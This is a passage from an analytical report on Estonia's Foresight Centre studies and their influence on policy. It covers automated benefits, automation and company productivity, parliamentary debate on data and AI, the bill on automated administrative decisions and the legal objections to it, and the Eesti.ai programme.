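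The main obstacle is that the state knows what individuals earn, but its information on household membership and assets is inaccurate or missing. Some eligible households would be hard to find, so 100 per cent take-up is the upper limit of what automation could achieve. Health-related benefits would be harder still because the Health Insurance Fund and the tax authority do not regularly exchange data. The possible savings there are also below 5 million euros. Koppel warns that income tests could lead some people to hide earnings or work less, which would reduce the savings.

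### Automation and productivity in companies

In the Centre's 2026 study of companies, researchers at the University of Tartu examined how management and skills affect what companies gain from technology. The Centre used the study in a short report that June, as part of its work for a group of competitiveness experts convened by parliament's Economic Affairs Committee.

In AM's *Raport hoiatab* (2026) ("Report warns"), the Centre's head of research, Uku Varblane, says that automation raises productivity by 6 to 9 per cent on average. When companies also change how they organise their work, the gain is 19 per cent in manufacturing and 23 per cent in knowledge-intensive services. Automation includes machinery and ordinary software, so these percentages are not estimates of what AI contributes.

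Varblane describes the link between automation and higher productivity as cause and effect, but the published figures show only that the two go together. AM's article gives no sample, period or statistical method. Well-managed companies are probably more likely to automate and reorganise, and more productive to begin with. A company may also invest because its orders are already growing. To separate these explanations, researchers would at least have to follow the same companies before and after they automated and compare them with similar ones that did not.

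The larger figures do not show whether automation and reorganisation strengthen each other or their separate effects simply add up, because AM reports no figure for companies that only reorganise. Suppose that manufacturers that only automate are 8 per cent more productive than those that do neither, and that manufacturers that only reorganise are 11 per cent more productive. Companies that do both would then be about 19 per cent more productive even if neither change made the other more effective. The two reinforce each other only if the combined gain is larger than that.

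Earlier work from Tartu suggests that the order of the changes may matter too. In a paper on technological and organisational innovation, Vahter and Vadi found that companies that stopped organisational innovation but continued technological innovation did no worse on average. This suggests that technology does not always need new organisational change alongside it. The finding is compatible with the 2026 figures, since a company may need to reorganise when it introduces a technology but not every year afterwards.

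The Tartu researchers offer skills as part of the explanation. Priit Vahter, a professor of applied economics at the university, told AM that companies which automate increasingly need people who can work well with others and coordinate staff, processes and technology. Employees who combine social, cognitive and technical skills earn about 6 per cent more than those with a narrower range. An earlier study by Pustovalova and Vahter found that companies automating for the first time initially place more value on social skills, while those that keep automating reward problem-solving. It also found that innovation can significantly benefit some groups of low-skilled workers, which is more hopeful than the Centre's scenarios in which automation mainly removes jobs.

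### Why AI use may stay at the level of single tasks

Estonian companies use AI more than the European Union average, but their overall use of digital technology is average. Varblane says they are fairly quick to try new tools but have a weaker digital base than companies in the Nordic countries and lack digital data to train AI. Given this and the figures on reorganisation, the Centre warns in its short report that many companies may use AI for separate tasks and never make the wider changes that raise productivity.

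A furniture maker, for example, might subscribe to a chatbot in minutes and use it to write product descriptions. This saves an employee a few hours a week, but the factory works as before. To gain more, the company could use AI to predict orders and plan production, although this may take years. It would first need reliable digital records of sales, stock and machine use, and its managers would have to use the predictions to decide what to buy and when people work.

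The OECD study by Russo and colleagues supports part of this concern, because companies can often adopt the most common uses of AI, such as marketing and administration, without changing how they make their products. But the study rates Estonia's starting point more highly, describing the country as well placed to benefit from AI because of its strong digital foundations and the public sector's positive attitude to new technology. The two assessments differ partly because Estonia's digital reputation comes largely from its public services, while the Centre was assessing companies.

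A 2020 OECD paper, *Digital technology adoption, productivity gains in adopting firms and sectoral spill-overs*, also found productivity gains, using combined survey and register data on Estonian companies. Companies that adopted digital technologies were consistently more productive, and others in the same sector showed signs of benefiting too, especially in manufacturing and in sectors with a lot of routine work. These data are too old to show the effects of today's AI.

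For AI itself, the closest comparison is *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce. Colajanni found that higher AI use went together with higher labour productivity from 2021 to 2025, most strongly for image recognition and process automation. The fixed-effects regression removes the influence of lasting differences between the units it compares, but not of other changes that happen at the same time as AI adoption, so the result is still an association. It does fit the Centre's argument, because process automation usually requires more change to a company's work than writing text does.

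Colajanni also found that small and medium-sized companies lag behind large ones in every country studied. The Centre sees a similar gap opening within Estonia, between companies that automated and digitalised early and those that did not. The early adopters are more open to further change and are advancing faster, which makes it harder for the others to catch up.

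## How parliament and government used the studies

A public body can commission a study, take part in it, cite its results, or make a decision because of it. Influence on a decision is the hardest to prove, because a ministry may reach the same conclusion as the Foresight Centre for its own reasons, or adopt one of the Centre's ideas without recording its source.

### Parliament

The Centre wrote its June 2026 company study on automation and productivity as part of its work for the Competitiveness Expert Council, which has operated under parliament's Economic Affairs Committee since 2023. The committee also receives the Centre's yearly report, so its members had more than one chance to hear the findings. The findings could have influenced them, but this is not evidence that members changed a bill or a budget as a result.

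On 18 March 2026 parliament's journal, Riigikogu Toimetised, brought together members from six parties to discuss data, privacy and AI, and published the conversation as *Andmete ajastu valikud* (2026) ("Choices in the age of data"). Andrei Korobeinik of the Centre Party, which has no connection with the Foresight Centre, wanted the state to help people who are running short of money before they apply for support. He also suggested using AI to invite people to medical screening according to their risk, not just their year of birth. This is close to the Foresight Centre's "Data-based prevention" scenario.

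Varro Vooglaid of the Conservative People's Party took the opposite view. He argued that mass data collection used to be less dangerous because nobody could process so much information, and that AI removes that protection. He expected a surveillance society to arrive in small, harmless-looking steps, such as cameras that record the number plate of every passing car. Madis Timpson of the Reform Party objected less to the technology than to the lack of public debate before the authorities introduce it. He said citizens have little chance to opt out of data collection and should know who uses their data, when and why.

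Others complained that the state makes too little use of the data it has. Helmen Kütt, a Social Democrat, described officials who send data to a ministry and then compile the same data again for a year-end report. Lea Danilson-Järg of Isamaa, a conservative party, had once asked Statistics Estonia for figures on the family and educational background of pensioners. The agency refused because it was not allowed to link the population register with pension data. Similar obstacles also hinder benefits based on household income.

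In these exchanges, the members argued from their own experience and principles, not from the Centre's surveys or scenarios. Both sides could have used the Centre's survey on the personal state, which found majority support for preventive help but not for automatic decisions.

### The Government Office

The Government Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, commissioned the 2022 data society study together with the Centre. This was a more explicit connection than the international governance comparison found between the Centre and the executive in general. According to the Institute of Baltic Studies, the company Levellab led the project, and the study's policy options were meant to inform decisions on the data economy and the use of data in government. The joint commission does not show whether the government adopted any of them.

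The Office also directs officials to the Centre's work. The guide *Mis on strateegiline tulevikeseire?* ("What is strategic foresight?") by Vallistu and Lüüs-Jakobs (2025) lists the Centre's scenario projects and studies among the available tools. According to the guide, officials do not have to write their own scenarios. They can test a policy against existing ones, most simply by listing its strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in each. An official planning an automatic benefit could do this with the three personal state scenarios in an afternoon, and would see that the benefit depends on public trust in one and on accurate household data in another.

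The guide is good evidence that the Government Office considers the Centre's work useful, but it is not entirely independent, because Johanna Vallistu also wrote the Centre's labour market scenarios and the authors thank Danilov for her feedback. It also does not show that officials follow its recommendations. Vallistu and Lüüs-Jakobs suggest that Estonia may need to change its planning laws to make foresight methods compulsory in long-term development plans. They write that officials may hesitate to use these methods because it is difficult to set aside public money for a scenario that will probably not happen, and because elections push attention towards current problems.

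Finland has a firmer arrangement. Its government must send parliament a report on the future at least once between elections, with information from every ministry, and parliament's committee for the future writes a response. This produces a public record of what each side thought of the other's work. Such a record is hard to find in Estonia.

### From the personal state to the automation bill

The personal state was a government aim as well as a subject of the Centre's studies. Tiit Riisalo, then minister of economic affairs and information technology, promoted it in 2024, the year the Centre published its three scenarios. The timing makes it hard to tell whether the Centre shaped the policy or was examining one the government had already chosen.

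Bill 866, on automated administrative procedure, sets out when a public agency may issue a decision by computer program without an official stepping in. The personal state would require such a rule, but it would also require permission to analyse people's data before they apply for anything. A similar bill lapsed when the previous Riigikogu's term ended in 2023, before Riisalo's policy and the Centre's 2024 studies.

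At the bill's latest confirmed stage, on 4 June 2026, parliament's Constitutional Committee was preparing it for second reading, according to the committee's minutes (Riigikogu põhiseaduskomisjon, 2026). Members mainly disagreed about two kinds of decision that a fixed rule does not settle. In the first, officials have discretion to weigh the circumstances and choose between several lawful outcomes. In the second, somebody has to interpret an open term in the law, such as "good reason".

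| Version | Decisions with discretion | Decisions with open legal terms |
|---|---|---|
| **First draft** | Any agency may automate them | Any agency may automate them |
| **Bill before the June amendments** | Only where a special law allows it | Only where a special law allows it |
| **Version the committee backed** | Only where a special law allows it | Any agency may automate them |
| **Isamaa's proposal** | Never | Never |

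Illimar Pärnamägi of the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs told the Constitutional Committee that the restriction on open terms went too far because it could block automation even where automation would work. Six members supported the ministry's wording and Priit Sibul of Isamaa abstained. Sibul then cast the only vote for his party's ban, and six members voted against it.

The bill's history shows little sign of the Centre. The bill's academic critics quote passages of the explanatory memorandum about lower costs and the reliability of software, and these passages do not cite the Centre. No one mentioned it in the committee's discussion of discretion either. The bill's right to contact a person and be heard resembles what Danilov called for in 2024, but a simpler explanation is that European data protection law already requires such safeguards.

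### Objections to the bill and the government's replies

The legal scholars Paloma Krõõt Tupay and Monika Mikiver set out the fullest objections on 6 February 2026 in the University of Tartu law faculty's opinion on the first draft, *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”*. They began with the constitution, which requires laws to be more precise the more deeply the state interferes with people's rights. The draft let each agency decide what to automate and how, whether for a minor formality or the withdrawal of a licence.

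The ministry had argued in the memorandum that software can exercise discretion if somebody first turns the considerations into rules. For example, a program could decide whether to charge interest on a late tax payment based on the length of the delay and the taxpayer's record. The ministry added that officials also make mistakes and give poor reasons, and that a good algorithm could increase the share of lawful decisions.

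Tupay and Mikiver replied that applying a rule differs from weighing a case. An official has to connect the purpose of the law with one person's circumstances and can be asked to justify the result. A faulty program repeats its error in every similar case, and a model that learns from past decisions may also learn past discrimination, even without data on sex or ethnicity. They quoted Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, who had said in September 2025 that people should not let a machine decide someone's fate.

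The argument about discretion is strong, but it covers two very different technologies. When a program compares household income with a legal limit, officials can check each step of the calculation and, if they find a mistake, correct every affected case. With a learning model, they may be unable to find a usable reason for a particular result. The bill is deliberately technology-neutral, so the same permission covers both. The later requirement for a special law answers much of the objection, since parliament would have to consider discretionary decisions one field at a time. That change followed the Tartu opinion, but the June minutes do not record what prompted it.

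The ministry's main transparency safeguard is that an automated decision must name the databases and information systems it relied on. People can then see where to look for wrong data, but not how the program used the data. Tupay and Mikiver cited a February 2020 ruling by a court in The Hague against SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government databases to identify possible benefit and tax fraud. The court found that people could not tell which risk indicators the system used, and that the law gave the state too much freedom to combine data.

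Estonia's Supreme Court asked for a rule that every automated decision carry an electronic seal to prove which agency issued it and that nobody has altered it. Pärnamägi told the Constitutional Committee that existing law was sufficient. He gave the example of the motor vehicle tax, where a decision takes effect as a database entry and the system adds a seal only when someone downloads it as a document. The ministry preferred to keep the bill's wording but offered a compromise with exceptions for decisions that an agency may announce informally. Nobody had estimated in detail what automatic seals would require of the state's computer systems.

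The first draft required agencies to tell people that they could speak to someone acting for the agency, and the ministry explained in the memorandum that an official must check a decision if the person asks. Tupay and Mikiver doubted that a right to contact made the right to a review clear enough. They also pointed out that a check on request helps only those who understand the decision well enough to challenge it. In June the committee agreed to make clear that both applicants and other parties to a case have the right to be heard, and that agencies must inform both. This protects more people, but those who find a decision hard to understand must still ask for a check themselves.

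The first draft allowed automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, if the person consented. Tupay and Mikiver consider consent generally unsuitable when a public authority asks for it, because the two sides are not equal and the person may not feel free to refuse. Their view conflicts with the Centre's 2024 report, in which Koppel called consent the strongest legal basis for proactive services. Tupay and Mikiver have the better case when a person needs the benefit, but consent is more convincing for an optional service that someone can refuse without losing anything.

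The scholars also asked who would be liable for damage. Estonian law makes the state responsible for harm that its officials cause, but part of the law refers to damage by a natural person, which does not fit software well. The scholars therefore favoured an explicit rule that the state is also responsible for harm caused by its information systems.

### Proactive services already in use

Some practices that worry critics do not depend on the bill. Dauri Kivipuur studied the Social Insurance Board for a master's thesis and described the results in *Mugavuse ja vabaduse vahetuskaup ehk Miks Eesti nähtamatu e-riik mind murelikuks teeb?* ("The trade-off between comfort and freedom, or why Estonia's invisible e-state worries me", Sirp, 2026). The board pays pensioners who live alone an allowance, without requiring them to apply. Another system checks nine state registers, including the prison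 register, to find young people who are neither working nor studying.

Officials justify this by "presumed will", the assumption that people who would benefit from a service agree to the analysis of their data. Kivipuur objects that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to interfere in their life, and that people who never have to act for themselves lose the habit of doing so. The Centre's survey is also evidence against relying on presumed will as a general rule, because support for preventive help was far from unanimous.

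Kivipuur's most serious finding is that the board had not made a separate data protection impact assessment for its new proactive services, which European law requires for large-scale automated decisions. Short passages in the memoranda to the relevant bills took its place. These analysed the effect on privacy thoroughly for the system for young people, but not at all for the pensioners' allowance. Kivipuur writes as an opponent of the proactive state. A defender could reply that an automatic payment to pensioners is far less intrusive than a search through nine registers, but that would justify only a shorter assessment, not the lack of one.

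### Eesti.ai

Eesti.ai, the national programme launched in 2026 to raise productivity through AI, comes closest to the subject of the company study. The Riigikogu gave Eesti.ai projects 10.98 million euros in the 2026 supplementary budget, which raised total expenditure by only 4.4 million. The stated aims include improving people's AI skills and making the public sector more efficient.

Better skills would solve only part of the problem of shallow AI use that the Centre warned about, because companies also need good data and managers willing to reorganise. Whether Eesti.ai avoids this problem therefore depends on how much its projects help companies change the way they work. The Riigikogu describes the spending without mentioning the Centre, and a shared interest in productivity is not evidence that the Centre's work led to the spending.

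### What Danilov expects foresight to do

In her slides on foresight and policy-making, Danilov lists what politicians and officials can gain: a better grasp of a subject and its links with others, an understanding of possible futures and of the consequences of their choices, contacts with researchers, and public discussion. Researchers learn what policy-makers need and have a better chance of influencing policy. She has never promised that a study will lead to a law, and she wants the work to be neutral and to stay out of day-to-day politics, which makes a party less likely to quote it in an argument over a bill. By her standard, the Centre's work would have succeeded if a member of parliament who sat on a steering committee later asked better questions about automation, even if the minutes never mentioned the Centre.
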